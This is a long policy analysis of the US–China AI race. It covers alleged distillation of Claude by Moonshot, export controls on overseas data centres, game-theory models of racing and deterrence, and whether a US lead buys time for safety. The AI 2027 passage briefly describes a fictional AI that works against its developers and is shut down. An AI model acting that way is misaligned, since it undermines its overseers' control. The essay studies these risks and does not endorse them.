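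Even if the accusations are all true, distillation can explain only part of what Chinese models can do. Anthropic's September count for Moonshot was more than 23 million exchanges. At a generous 10,000 tokens each, that would be about 230 billion tokens. Moonshot trained Kimi K2, its much smaller 2025 model, on 15.5 trillion tokens, about 67 times as many. K3 must have got most of its knowledge elsewhere, and Claude's answers could have mattered mainly in the last stage of training, when a developer teaches a model how to work through tasks. DeepSeek's experiment with 800,000 examples suggests that this stage can still make a big difference.

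The dates further limit how much Fable could have contributed to K3. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, and Moonshot announced K3 just over five weeks later, on 16 July. A model with 2.8 trillion parameters takes months to train, so Moonshot could have used Fable's outputs only near the end of training. The campaign that OpenAI described began within two weeks of K3's announcement and can hardly have affected K3, though it might have helped with Kimi K3.1 Pro in October. Moonshot had more time to learn from older Claude models.

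The Decoder suggests that K3's weakness in offensive hacking is another kind of evidence. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws in the Chrome browser into working attacks, K3 scored 32%, against 76% for the leading US models. The US models took full control of the target in 20 of 41 cases and K3 in none. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests of this sort, so a model that had learned from Claude's public answers would have seen few examples. That would explain why K3 did well on programming and office work but badly on ExploitBench.

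The hypothesis is reasonable, but K3 was also far behind on the hardest FrontierMath problems, and Anthropic has no reason to block mathematics. A simpler explanation is that Moonshot focused on the skills its customers pay for. Copying alone also would not explain why K3 ranked first for web page design, ahead of the models it had supposedly copied.

### Chips abroad and at home

The evidence that Moonshot depends on American hardware is better than the evidence about distillation because it comes from more sources. Besides the US government's statement, The Information reported that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to developing K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026). Reuters' sources said that Moonshot rents computing power abroad to train its models. The US government is the only source for the claim that the chips were GB300s in Thailand.

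Alibaba may have a similar arrangement. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) links to a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix ran Nvidia chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia.

Moonshot usually leaves six months between major releases, and expects this to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its computing in overseas data centres. If each major release needs a fixed amount of compute, a doubled interval implies that roughly half of Moonshot's compute is abroad. The true share is probably higher, because some of the six months presumably goes on work that more chips wouldn't speed up.

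Estimates for the two countries as a whole are rougher and older. Epoch AI surveyed large AI clusters in spring 2025 and placed 75% of their combined computing power in the United States and 15% in China. The survey covered only 10–20% of the world's capacity, and it counted clusters by location, so chips that a Chinese company rented in Malaysia did not count as Chinese.

Figures from 2025 also suggest a large gap in chip supply between China and the US. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, the leading Chinese chip designer, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. A month later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that OpenAI alone would have more than a million AI chips running by December. Both countries have built a great deal since then, so the size of the gap may now be different.

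### What Chinese developers can do alone

Chinese developers have made up for some of this shortage with better methods, many of which they have published. DeepSeek V3, the model underneath R1, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, which reduces the computation needed to train and run it. DeepSeek reported that the main training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a slower version of the H100 made for the Chinese market, at a rental cost of about $5.6 million. That figure excludes staff, earlier experiments and the price of the chips.

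The R1 paper contains stronger evidence of independence. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero by giving V3 problems with checkable answers and rewarding it for correct ones. R1-Zero developed long written reasoning without examples to copy. OpenAI had demonstrated such reasoning in September 2024 but did not disclose its method. DeepSeek therefore developed its own method four months after learning that the capability was possible.

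Z.ai did something similar in November 2026. When its large model was delayed, it released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. The company says a new design lets GLM-5.4 perform as well as models with two to three trillion parameters. If outside tests confirm this, restrictions will have pushed Z.ai towards a method that needs less hardware.

This work shows independence in ideas, but DeepSeek still did it on Nvidia chips. The main evidence about hardware is Meituan's LongCat 2.0, which was trained entirely on Chinese chips. Gul calls that the most impressive thing about it. Its popularity on OpenRouter is weaker evidence of quality than it looks, because customers there also choose by price. LongCat proves that a company can train a large, useful model on Chinese chips, but not that anyone can yet train one as strong as K3 that way, or do it as quickly.

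Z.ai may be a better test of whether Chinese capability depends on US chips, because it has switched on part of its own data centre, which runs on Chinese chips. Moonshot also plans to approach Chinese chipmakers.

### The November 2026 rule on overseas data centres

Until November, US export controls applied mainly to the movement of chips. A Chinese company could not buy Nvidia's best chips without a licence, but it could rent time on them in Malaysia or Thailand. The US government now wants to stop this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November and requires a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that provides a significant amount of compute to companies headquartered in China. The bureau will decide on applications case by case.

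"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it performs per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does about 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives 16,000 units. The limit is therefore about 750 H100s, or 330 of the newer B200s.

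A cluster of 750 H100s could repeat DeepSeek V3's main training run in about five months. A run of 10^26 operations, the reporting threshold in Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, would take the same cluster roughly ten years. A limit of 750 H100s leaves a Chinese company enough compute for research and for serving customers, but not for training a frontier model.

An operator can't get around the limit by spreading a customer's work over several buildings. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that the bureau counts data centres together if they share work over a network. The rule also covers chips already abroad if their owner later rents them to Chinese customers above the limit. It exempts recommendation systems, such as those that choose videos or products for users.

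According to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, the rule's other main part requires exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any of five countries where the US government sees a high risk that buyers will pass them on: Brazil, Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand. Companies with US headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or tighter chip controls of their own.

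The rule has weak points. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those without one after that date risk future export restrictions, which may not deter an operator that already has all the chips it wants. Morrison Foerster also calls some of the bureau's claims about the legality of earlier rentals contestable, so Moonshot's alleged use of chips in Thailand may have been lawful at the time. The rule also does not affect chips already in China.

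In response to the rule, some data centres in Asia are looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones, according to The Business Times, and the price of an hour on Nvidia's B300 chip has fallen 7% since the end of October, to $7.19. If American developers rent that capacity instead, the rule will shift compute from Chinese companies to their competitors. Moonshot has been trying to rent more compute in Europe, but the same limit applies there.

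### Late models

US companies have meanwhile made copying harder by closing suspicious accounts, hiding their models' reasoning and telling one another what they learn about copying campaigns. Z.ai meant to release GLM-5.5, a model of about 3 trillion parameters, in November. One of Reuters' sources blamed the delay partly on better safeguards against distillation. The chip rule can't have caused much of the delay, because it took effect on 19 November and gave existing rentals another 90 days. The same source expects the rule to matter later, and to push a release planned for the end of the year into the first quarter of 2027 or beyond.

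GLM-5.5 is also four times the size of the models Z.ai has released so far, and a first attempt at that scale could easily run late even without US restrictions.

The longer interval forecast for Moonshot assumes that the company loses all its overseas compute, which licences, evasion or gaps in the rule might prevent. If that loss happens, Kimi K4 would arrive around the middle of 2027. A six-month delay with no gain in ability would put the model six months further behind at release, but China's overall lag would grow by that much only if no other Chinese developer released an equally capable model sooner.

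Each US company can protect its own models against distillation, but a copier needs only one strong model with weaker protection, as Moonshot's switch to Google and Meta illustrates. Chinese developers can also learn from one another. K3's weights are public, so any other developer can now use whatever K3 may have learned from Claude, and Anthropic cannot prevent it.

### If US developers slowed down

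A US company considering a pause to work on safety needs to know whether Chinese developers would slow down too. If they can only copy US models, they would approach the US level and stop there. If they can make progress without US models, they would catch up after six months and then pull ahead. They probably depend on US models to some extent, which would put the outcome between these two cases.

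Assume that Chinese models are L months behind and that both sides are moving at the same speed. A share s of Chinese progress comes from copying US models and the rest from the developers' own work. Assume also that copying gets slower in proportion as the gap closes, because less is left to copy. If US progress stops but the existing models stay on sale, the Chinese developers draw level after

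T = (L / s) × ln(1 / (1 − s)) months.

If the US companies also manage to end copying altogether, only the developers' own work is left, and T = L / (1 − s). With a lag of six months, this gives:

| Share of Chinese progress from copying | Months to draw level, copying continues | Months to draw level, copying ends |
|---|---|---|
| none | 6 | 6 |
| 25% | 7 | 8 |
| 50% | 8 | 12 |
| 75% | 11 | 24 |
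| 90% | 15 | 60 |

Even if half of Chinese progress came from copying, Chinese developers would take only about two months longer to catch up during a US pause, because they would still have six months of American progress to learn from when it began. Dependence on US models would delay them much longer only if it were nearly total or if US companies could cut off access. Outsiders can't copy a strong model by querying it if the company never releases it.

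Nobody knows what share of Chinese capability depends on US models. Reuters' reporting on delayed models is the best evidence that the share is well above zero, because better safeguards would not have delayed a developer that had no use for US models' answers. The best evidence that it is well below 100% is R1-Zero and the small volume of exchanges with US models compared with what a model needs for its whole training.

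A pause by US developers would not reduce Moonshot's access to chips. The US government would have to do that through export controls. Even without any copying of US models, controls that halved the speed of Chinese developers' own work would mean they needed 12 months to catch up instead of six. The evidence from Moonshot suggests that controls could have an effect of about this size on one company. Safety plans that rely on Chinese dependence therefore need both effective export controls and restraint by US developers, whatever effect the controls have on relations with Beijing.

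The US lead also depends on the Chinese developer that relies least on US models and chips, not on the average one. Moonshot is unusually exposed because it trains abroad. Z.ai has Chinese chips, Meituan has already trained a model without Nvidia, and dozens of other companies are looking for ways around the same obstacles. If GLM-5.5 and Kimi K4 both come out late and no other Chinese model takes their place, the case for dependence will be much stronger. A strong model trained on Chinese chips in the first half of 2027 would be the best evidence against dependence.

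## Whether the two countries are in a symmetric race

How Chinese developers would respond to a US pause depends on their aims as well as on which chips they can get. US-centred analysis often assumes that they have the same aims as American developers. That would be a safe assumption in a symmetric race, where the two sides are alike in everything that affects their choices: capability, aims, information about each other, industry structure and available options. The United States and China are alike in some of these respects and very different in others.

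### Capability

The two countries' best public models are about six months apart, which is close enough to call a race, but the funding behind them is much less equal. Chan (2026), a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Alibaba planned to invest more than $53 billion in AI over three years, or about $18 billion a year. Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, an average of more than $160 billion each.

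China is ahead in electricity and manufacturing. It added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and its additions over the past four years equal the capacity of the whole US grid. The Chinese company Unitree built more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, which is more impressive as manufacturing than as AI. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), an account of July's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai, describes Unitree's work on software and training as limited.

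*Two Loops* (2026), published by the USCC, a commission that advises Congress on China, argues that Chinese industry generates data as it uses AI, that developers can use this data to improve their models, and that US chip controls do little to stop this. If so, comparisons of only chatbots and coding models miss part of China's strength.

### Aims

Interior Secretary Doug Burgum has warned of an "AI arms race", and OpenAI has said China is determined to overtake the United States by 2030. ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* points out that such talk assumes China is also sprinting towards artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most human intellectual work.

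Chan told the committee that Chinese policymakers instead want to use AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that makes the rest of the economy more productive. The government's "AI Plus" programme promotes AI in manufacturing, health care, drug discovery, scientific research, education and public services. Chan compares one Chinese programme to the Manhattan Project, but that programme aims to make the country self-sufficient in semiconductors. Leopold Aschenbrenner had expected governments to make an effort on that scale to build superhuman AI.

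Xi Jinping's speech at the Shanghai conference fits this account. Kristy Loke, a contributor to Graylin and colleagues' report, notes that Xi put openness and shared benefits at the centre of China's AI policy. She infers that Beijing doesn't regard a lead of a few months as decisive. A conference speech is aimed at a foreign audience, but the spending on chips and factories also supports her inference.

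Chinese companies talk about AGI much more than their government does. In July 2026, Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie told staff that the company would spend two years on frontier research and "would not pursue short-term monetisation from AI applications" (Jiang, 2026, *China’s Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI*). A few days earlier, MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, had promised to take no salary until the company reached AGI. Chan lists DeepSeek and Alibaba among the companies that talk of AGI, and the Thai news site SpringNews (2026) describes AGI as the vision of Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin.

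Some of this is aimed at investors. MiniMax's shares fell to their lowest price since its January listing within days of Yan's promise, and a distant goal is a convenient answer to shareholders who ask about revenue. Z.ai's commitment is more persuasive because keeping it would mean giving up income from applications.

The companies may also mean something more modest by AGI than Americans do. Graylin found that Chinese developers generally define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and see it as one long-term goal among several. But Tang defined it more ambitiously, as AI that captures "the aggregation of all human intelligence".

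Spreading AI through the economy and building AGI can also be part of the same plan. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET at Georgetown University, describes AGI initiatives in Wuhan that expose AI to real-world problems to make it more general. A researcher who believes in this approach would support "AI Plus" as a way to reach AGI.

The two countries' leading companies therefore have similar aims, but their governments probably don't. This difference is less reassuring than it sounds, because Z.ai and Moonshot can keep working on AGI as long as Beijing lets them, whether or not Beijing wants AGI itself.

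### Information

Chinese developers publish weights and detailed technical reports, so American researchers can study the internals of the finished models. Chinese researchers, however, can only query the best US models without access to their weights, and they can't query unreleased ones.

Espionage probably favours China. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) argued that security was lax at even the largest US laboratories, while Chinese laboratories were harder to infiltrate because they had close ties to the state and China faced fewer limits on counterintelligence. Washington may therefore know more about the models China has released, and Beijing may know more about the models US companies are still building. Nobody outside the intelligence services can check this, and US companies may have improved their security since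 2025.

Arnold cites a report that senior officials in both the Biden and Trump administrations admitted DeepSeek R1 had caught them off guard, even though DeepSeek had published its work on V3, R1's base model, weeks earlier. US agencies that count chips and data centres can easily miss a better training method.

### Industrial structure

Gul argues that because China has dozens of competitive developers, compared with three at the US frontier, others can take over if one or two fail. Having so many developers also makes China harder to predict. Xiaomi released its first MiMo model in 2025 and within a year accounted for nearly a fifth of the text processed through OpenRouter.

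The Chinese field may be shrinking, however. Graylin reports that the Shanghai conference displayed more than 100 models in 2025 and far fewer in 2026. This doesn't contradict Gul, who counted companies that maintain their own models rather than exhibits. But an analyst shouldn't assume that there will still be dozens of these companies in two years.

Chinese companies compete as fiercely with one another as with American companies, according to Gul. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also compete fiercely with one another. A company in either country that slowed down for safety would probably fall behind domestic rivals before foreign ones. In this respect, the two industries are more alike than one would expect from the number of companies in each.

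The Chinese state is closer to its AI companies than the US government is to its own. DeepSeek is now partly state-owned, and central and local governments want shares in other AI start-ups. Companies that plan to expand abroad often resist, because a state shareholder puts off foreign customers. If Beijing wanted its developers to work on one project, it would have more ways to bring that about than Washington would, but it would also have more companies to direct.

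American developers mostly keep their best models closed because they earn money by selling access. Chinese developers give up less revenue by giving models away. Graylin found that text models earn little in China and that foreign demand now drives the companies' growth. Open weights help attract foreign users. Airbnb's customer service agent, for example, relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen.

This difference could disappear. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* says government support played a substantial role in China's open models and warns that this support may not last. In July 2026 the Commerce Ministry reportedly met Alibaba, ByteDance and others to discuss limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models, both open and closed (Nusca 2026, *China mulls limiting foreign access to advanced AI models*). Heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin that month that they were under no pressure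 to close their weights. He suggests that they hadn't been told, that officials disagreed with each other, or that the planned restriction was narrower than a general ban.

### Options

The United States and China have different options because the United States is ahead. A US company can pause and still lead for a while, but a Chinese company that pauses falls further behind. Chinese developers can copy US methods and avoid US mistakes, while US developers have less to copy. The US government can also restrict the chips that Chinese developers need. The Chinese government has mostly responded by trying to replace those chips, and Chinese products reached 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025.

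China could also let American companies pay for the most expensive research and concentrate on using the results, an option Washington rarely considers for itself. This would suit the aims that Chan describes, though China isn't ahead in every form of adoption. DigiChina's *Forum* on the country's new Five-Year Plan cites an estimate that China's "cloud utilization rate", the share of organisations' computing potential in use through the cloud, is about 28%, against about 60% in the United States.

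### A two-player example

Game theory shows which of these differences affect the decision to race. Suppose each government can either race or hold back, giving up some speed for safety. The table gives each outcome's value to the United States and then to China. The numbers are invented, and only their ranking matters for the first result.

| | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| United States holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
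| United States races | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 5 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better in both cases, and the same is true for China. So both race and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both held back. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and a promise to hold back does not solve it, because each side gains by breaking it.

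Now suppose a country that races is likely to build a system nobody can control. The expected harm reduces the value of racing alone from 5 to 2. If the other side holds back, holding back is worth 3 and racing 2, so neither government has a reason to break an agreement to hold back. But if the other side races, racing is still worth 1 and holding back 0, so once both are racing, neither gains by stopping alone.

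Which of the two happens depends on what each government expects the other to do. If the United States believes that China will hold back with probability q, holding back is worth 3q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better only if q is more than one half. An uncontrolled system would also harm a country that held back. If we account for this by subtracting 3 from both sides' payoffs whenever either races, mutual racing is worth −2 to each and the threshold falls to one fifth.

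Fear on one side is not enough to stop the race. If Washington values racing alone at 2 but Beijing still values it at 5, Beijing will race whatever Washington does. Washington then gets 0 if it holds back and 1 if it races, so it races too, even though it believes the race is dangerous.

This is closer to the present situation than either symmetric case. Graylin doubts that proposals about losing control of AI will get far with Chinese officials, who are more concerned with controlling information. His co-author Paul Triolo sees that starting to change. The Chinese experts Graylin met were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its side of an agreement. In the example, that doubt means a low q, which is enough to make a government race even if it fears the technology.

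Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a study for the research organisation RAND, give a general version. The country that develops AGI first gets A, and the other, which adopts it later, gets B. If both choose the same speed, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the cautious country's chance falls to x. Both countries lose c if either accelerates. A country that accelerates alone therefore raises its expected payoff by

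(0.5 − x)(A − B) − c.

If this is positive, racing dominates. If it is negative, mutual restraint is stable, but so is mutual racing.

The formula also applies when the governments have different aims. Let A = 10, x = 0.25 and c = 1. Suppose B is 2 for the United States, which wants to be first, and 8 for China, which mainly wants to use the technology. Accelerating alone changes the US payoff by 0.25 × 8 − 1 = 1, so the United States accelerates. It changes China's payoff by 0.25 × 2 − 1 = −0.5, so China would hold back if the United States did. But once the United States accelerates, China suffers the harm anyway and gains 0.5 by joining in, so both countries race.

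RAND's model doesn't include a cost for racing itself, such as the price of data centres. China would stay out of the race only if that cost were more than 0.5. It could then sensibly let American companies go first and adopt AGI later, and the United States would have no rival in the race.

These examples treat each country as one decision-maker, although the US frontier belongs to three companies and the Chinese one to many. They also allow only two speeds, give both countries the same starting position, and have each government choose once without watching the other. Abraham and colleagues examine a repeated version in which AGI may arrive in any round. In that version, restraint is easier to maintain if careful development brings large benefits in the meantime and AGI is unlikely to arrive soon. But a threat to resume racing deters cheating only if the country making the threat can detect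 the cheating.

### Mutual sabotage as deterrence

Both examples also leave out the option of attacking the other side's project, which is central to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, March 2025). Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, and argue that major powers would sabotage a rival's project before it could build one. They expect this because the rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the superintelligence, and would put everyone in danger if it lost control.

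"Superintelligence Strategy" describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, in which states threaten to stop a rival's AI project before it succeeds, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in mutual assured destruction. The attacks could start with covert sabotage, then escalate to open cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and wider hostilities. The paper recommends that governments explain these steps of escalation to one another, build data centres away from cities and agree on inspections, so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

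A country doesn't need the best AI to sabotage a rival's, so MAIM requires less equality in capability than a race does. But the weaker side must notice the rival's bid for dominance in time, believe that its success would be decisive, be able to do enough damage, and be willing to risk retaliation.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney object that two countries close together in AI development may never have a decisive gap between them. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that AI systems doing AI research without human help, which they call an intelligence recursion, could turn a small lead into a huge one. They expect this to take months to years, and the timing matters most for a country that is six months behind. If the recursion took two years, that country could begin its own long before the leader finished, and would have less reason to attack. It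 would have to detect a two-month recursion and act almost at once.

The weaker side's beliefs are harder to establish. Hendrycks and Khoja think Americans should assume Chinese analysts are as alert to the strategic importance of AI as US analysts are. That may well be true of intelligence agencies, which routinely spy on rivals. But this is again an assumption that the two countries are symmetric. A government that regards AI mainly as a way to improve its factories may not risk a war over an American training run.

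*Refining MAIM* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tests the MAIM proposal against seven conditions for successful deterrence and finds several missing. The line a rival must not cross is unclear, because AI takes over research gradually and a state can always claim that its latest step was small. A foreign government would also struggle to detect a crossing from outside. It could demand inspections under threat of attack, but it would need the information from those inspections to know when to attack.

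MIRI also doubts that sabotage would stop a project. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to an earlier one after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges within its reach. In the war games that MIRI describes, the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects, which slowed the projects without stopping them. If a state believes that superintelligence would give it world dominance, a delay would do little to deter it, so the other side would have to threaten something worse than sabotage.

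Hendrycks and Khoja answer that deterrence can be useful without preventing superintelligence. A state that expects sabotage must spend money on protection, which slows its research, and it may choose less dangerous methods. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need exact lines, because nobody has taken down the US power grid even though US generals have never said precisely which cyberattack would bring a nuclear response. The first answer is sound, but in giving it they concede that malfunction is not assured. The comparison with the grid is weaker, because everyone would notice a national blackout, whereas the start of automated research would look from outside like a data centre at work.

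They have a better answer to critics who warn that poor information could lead to war. They argue that states would fear a rival's superintelligence even if no one had proposed MAIM, so states should make the resulting threats more predictable. This argument supports talks about limits and inspections, but it gives little reason to think that the threats would work. The situation could also become more dangerous as security improved. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, only the threat of missile strikes would remain.

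The Chinese industry also makes a poor target for American sabotage. An attack on one company would leave many others operating and could not reach weights already downloaded. If Moonshot trains its models in rented data centres abroad, as Reuters' sources say, attacking its chips would mean attacking facilities in a third country.

Other strategists would rather reduce the reward for being first. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes making a country resilient enough to get through a period in which a rival has AGI and it doesn't. In RAND's formula, this raises B, which weakens the incentive to race. The strategy also doesn't depend on knowing what Beijing wants, since a country can protect itself whether or not its rival is racing.

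### Companies and governments

The evidence supports a roughly symmetric race between companies, but not between governments. The leading developers in the two countries are months apart, say they want AGI and face strong competition at home. Washington and Beijing, however, appear to want different things from AI, they have different information about each other, and the United States, as leader and chip supplier, has options that China lacks.

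An analyst who predicts China's behaviour by imagining Washington in its place will therefore tend to overestimate the chance that China starts a crash programme for AGI or sabotages an American one. But the same analyst may underestimate how hard the race would be to stop, expecting a change of policy in Beijing to be enough even though Chinese companies have their own reasons to continue.

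## Whether a US lead buys time for safety

A US company can pause and still be ahead of its Chinese rivals for a while, and a common American argument for staying ahead is that developers could use this time for safety. The argument has four premises:

1. The United States is some months ahead of China.
2. Researchers can use those months for safety work that they could not finish with development going at full speed.
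3. The leading developer will slow down and use the months in this way.
4. No Chinese developer will overtake it in the meantime.

If one of these is false, a lead may still be worth having for military or commercial reasons, but it doesn't buy safety.

### Who makes the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that a US lead would buy time for safety in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024. He expected the most dangerous period to be an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems take over AI research and quickly build better successors. He thought that at a critical moment developers might have to wait six months for more assurance that their systems were safe, or move a large share of their compute to alignment research, which tries to get AI systems to do what people intend. The US could wait six months and stay ahead if it had the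 two-year lead he hoped for, but not if it had the two-month lead he feared.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, first defended a US lead in print out of concern about military and strategic power, rather than as a way to buy time for safety. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), he argued that AI smarter than nearly all humans would require millions of chips, that well-enforced controls could keep China from getting them, and that the United States might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one.

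Amodei added the safety argument about a week later, in an interview with the podcast ChinaTalk. He said that if the United States were two years ahead, it could perhaps spend six months of that time making its own systems safe and still be in front. He preferred to gain that lead through export controls rather than faster development, because a country that speeds up to stay ahead has less time to be careful. He also said the plan might be futile. In an April 2025 essay, he wrote that he most wanted to use the time for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, which he hoped would become an "MRI for AI".

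AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the same month, shows how such a plan could play out. In the story, the American company OpenBrain is two months ahead of its Chinese rival, DeepCent, when OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest AI is working against them. In one of the two endings, a committee of executives and officials votes 6 to 4 to slow down. OpenBrain shuts the system off and trains a replacement whose reasoning people can read. The replacement speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for the old system.

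By December 2027 DeepCent has caught up with OpenBrain. OpenBrain regains an advantage only because the president has closed the five next-largest US projects and sold OpenBrain most of their compute, which gives it five times as much as DeepCent. Kokotajlo and colleagues say they don't recommend this ending as a plan, though they think slowing down was the better choice. Even in their story, a two-month lead is enough to achieve safety only when the government also takes over the industry.

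### A model of lead and safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models the connection between lead and safety as a game. Each team has a fixed capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. That AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

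Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0, whoever causes it. It values another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards that team. A team with e = 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with e = 1 thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose there are two teams that know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can let the leader win, which is worth s(1 − e) to it. Or it can cut its own precautions until it just overtakes. To make up the difference in capability, its safety has to be slightly lower than s − Δ. Its chance of success is then also about s − Δ, so overtaking is worth that much. The follower therefore holds back only if

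s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, which simplifies to s ≤ Δ / e.

Safety can't be higher than 1, so the highest safety level the leader can sustain is min(1, Δ/e). Armstrong and colleagues give the same result.

For example, let e = 0.8 and Δ = 0.2. The leader can choose a safety level of up to 0.25 without giving the follower a reason to overtake. At 0.25, the follower gets 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 by letting the leader win and 0.25 − 0.2 = 0.05 by overtaking. If the leader chose 0.5, the follower would get 0.1 by letting it win and almost 0.3 by overtaking, so it would overtake.

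| Lead Δ | Enmity e | Leader's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.125 | 87.5% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.25 | 75% |

Halving the lead from 0.2 to 0.1 cuts safety from 0.25 to 0.125. Halving the enmity as well brings it back to 0.25.

The number of teams also affects safety. Armstrong and colleagues draw each team's capability at random between 0 and a maximum, μ, so the average gap between the top two of n teams is μ/(n + 1). If μ is 0.6, that gap is 0.2 with two teams and 0.1 with five. Going from two teams to five therefore reduces safety by as much, on average, as halving the lead. The growing number of Chinese developers gives a leading company more reason to cut corners, because it puts more rivals close behind.

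Their least intuitive result is that disaster can be less likely when teams know less about capabilities. With two teams, μ = 0.6 and e = 0.8, the chance of disaster averages 75% if everyone knows everyone's capability, but 62.5% if nobody knows even their own. A team that knows it is only just ahead has a strong reason to drop precautions, while a team that knows nothing has to settle for a middling level of precaution. If this carries over to real companies, the public rankings showing how close Kimi K3 came to the best US models may have made the race a little more dangerous.

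### What the model leaves out

We can't use the model to judge whether six months is enough, because Δ is not measured in months. In the model, only the follower gives the leader a reason to hurry, so the leader always chooses complete safety once Δ is larger than e. This takes for granted the argument's third premise, that the leader will use its lead for safety. A real company with a comfortable lead would still earn money sooner by releasing sooner, so it might not use the lead for safety at all.

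Both teams in the model also know how dangerous each safety level is. Real developers disagree about this, and a company that thinks the risk is small will see little reason to use a lead to reduce it.

The race in the model ends when the first team finishes, but in reality the follower would build a similar system some months later, and the leader's precautions would not make that system safe. Aschenbrenner's answer is that the winner should use its advantage to enforce safety rules on everyone else. This requires a much larger lead than a six-month pause alone, because the leader must still be far ahead after the pause.

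In Armstrong and colleagues' model, all the teams have the same enmity towards one another. They mention that enmity could vary between teams, which would be the natural way to represent several American and several Chinese companies.

### How long safety work takes

Amodei proposed spending a quarter of a two-year lead on safety. Today's lead is roughly six months, so the same share would be about six weeks. A company willing to give up its whole lead would have several months, and somewhat longer if Chinese developers depend on copying US models.

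Anthropic's staff had Claude Mythos Preview for six weeks before its limited release. A few weeks is enough time for some useful work, such as looking for dangerous abilities, repairing filters and warning the people whose software a model could attack.

The interpretability work that Amodei had in mind takes much longer. In April 2025 he expected interpretability to become a reliable way of diagnosing even very advanced models within five to ten years, or between 2030 and 2035. He also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027. On these dates, reliable interpretability would arrive at least three years after such AI, so even a two-year lead would be too short. A weaker form of his argument still holds, because he thought every advance in interpretability would help catch some problems. Anthropic also had the more modest goal of detecting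 most model problems by 2027.

Kokotajlo is more pessimistic. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising an interview with him, report that he considers alignment probably solvable, but not in three months and probably not in time. *AI 2027* addresses the lack of time by having AI do the research. According to a companion post, *OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, hundreds of top human researchers would need many years to do the same work without AI.

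Each pause also uses up part of a lead. A company that stopped for two months before each major release would lose six months over three releases, unless it moved faster than its rivals in between. The timing of a pause therefore matters. Pausing just before the most dangerous system is built lets researchers study something close to it, but they have to recognise when they have reached that point. In *AI 2027* the warning signs are circumstantial, and several executives want to carry on because DeepCent is only two months behind.

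### Rivals inside the United States

Even if the US has a lead over China, each US company decides for itself whether to slow down. In July 2026 Anthropic's closest competitor was OpenAI, whose GPT-5.6 Sol was only one point behind Claude Fable 5 on the Artificial Analysis index. If Anthropic had paused for a few weeks, it could have lost first place to OpenAI long before any Chinese developer caught up.

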